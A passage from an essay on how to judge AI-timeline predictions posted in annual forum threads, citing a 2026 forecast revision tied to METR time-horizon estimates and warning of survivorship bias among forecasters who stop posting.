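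Never changing a predicted date doesn't prove insight either, since the user may be ignoring the news. Predictions are easier to judge when people explain each change. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. He changed it partly because of a new estimate that METR's time horizon was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. If users in the annual threads gave reasons like this, readers could see whether those users were responding to evidence and whether they ever moved a date later when progress was slower than they expected.

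Replies with several predictions about the next year or two would be the most informative. Someone who understood where AI was going should have expected fast progress in mathematics and programming but little effect on GDP by 2026, while someone who expects everything soon would probably have put household robots, cures for major diseases and mass unemployment in the same few years. The record would also have to include people who stopped posting. If users tend to leave after their predicted dates pass, those who remain will look like better forecasters than the original group was.
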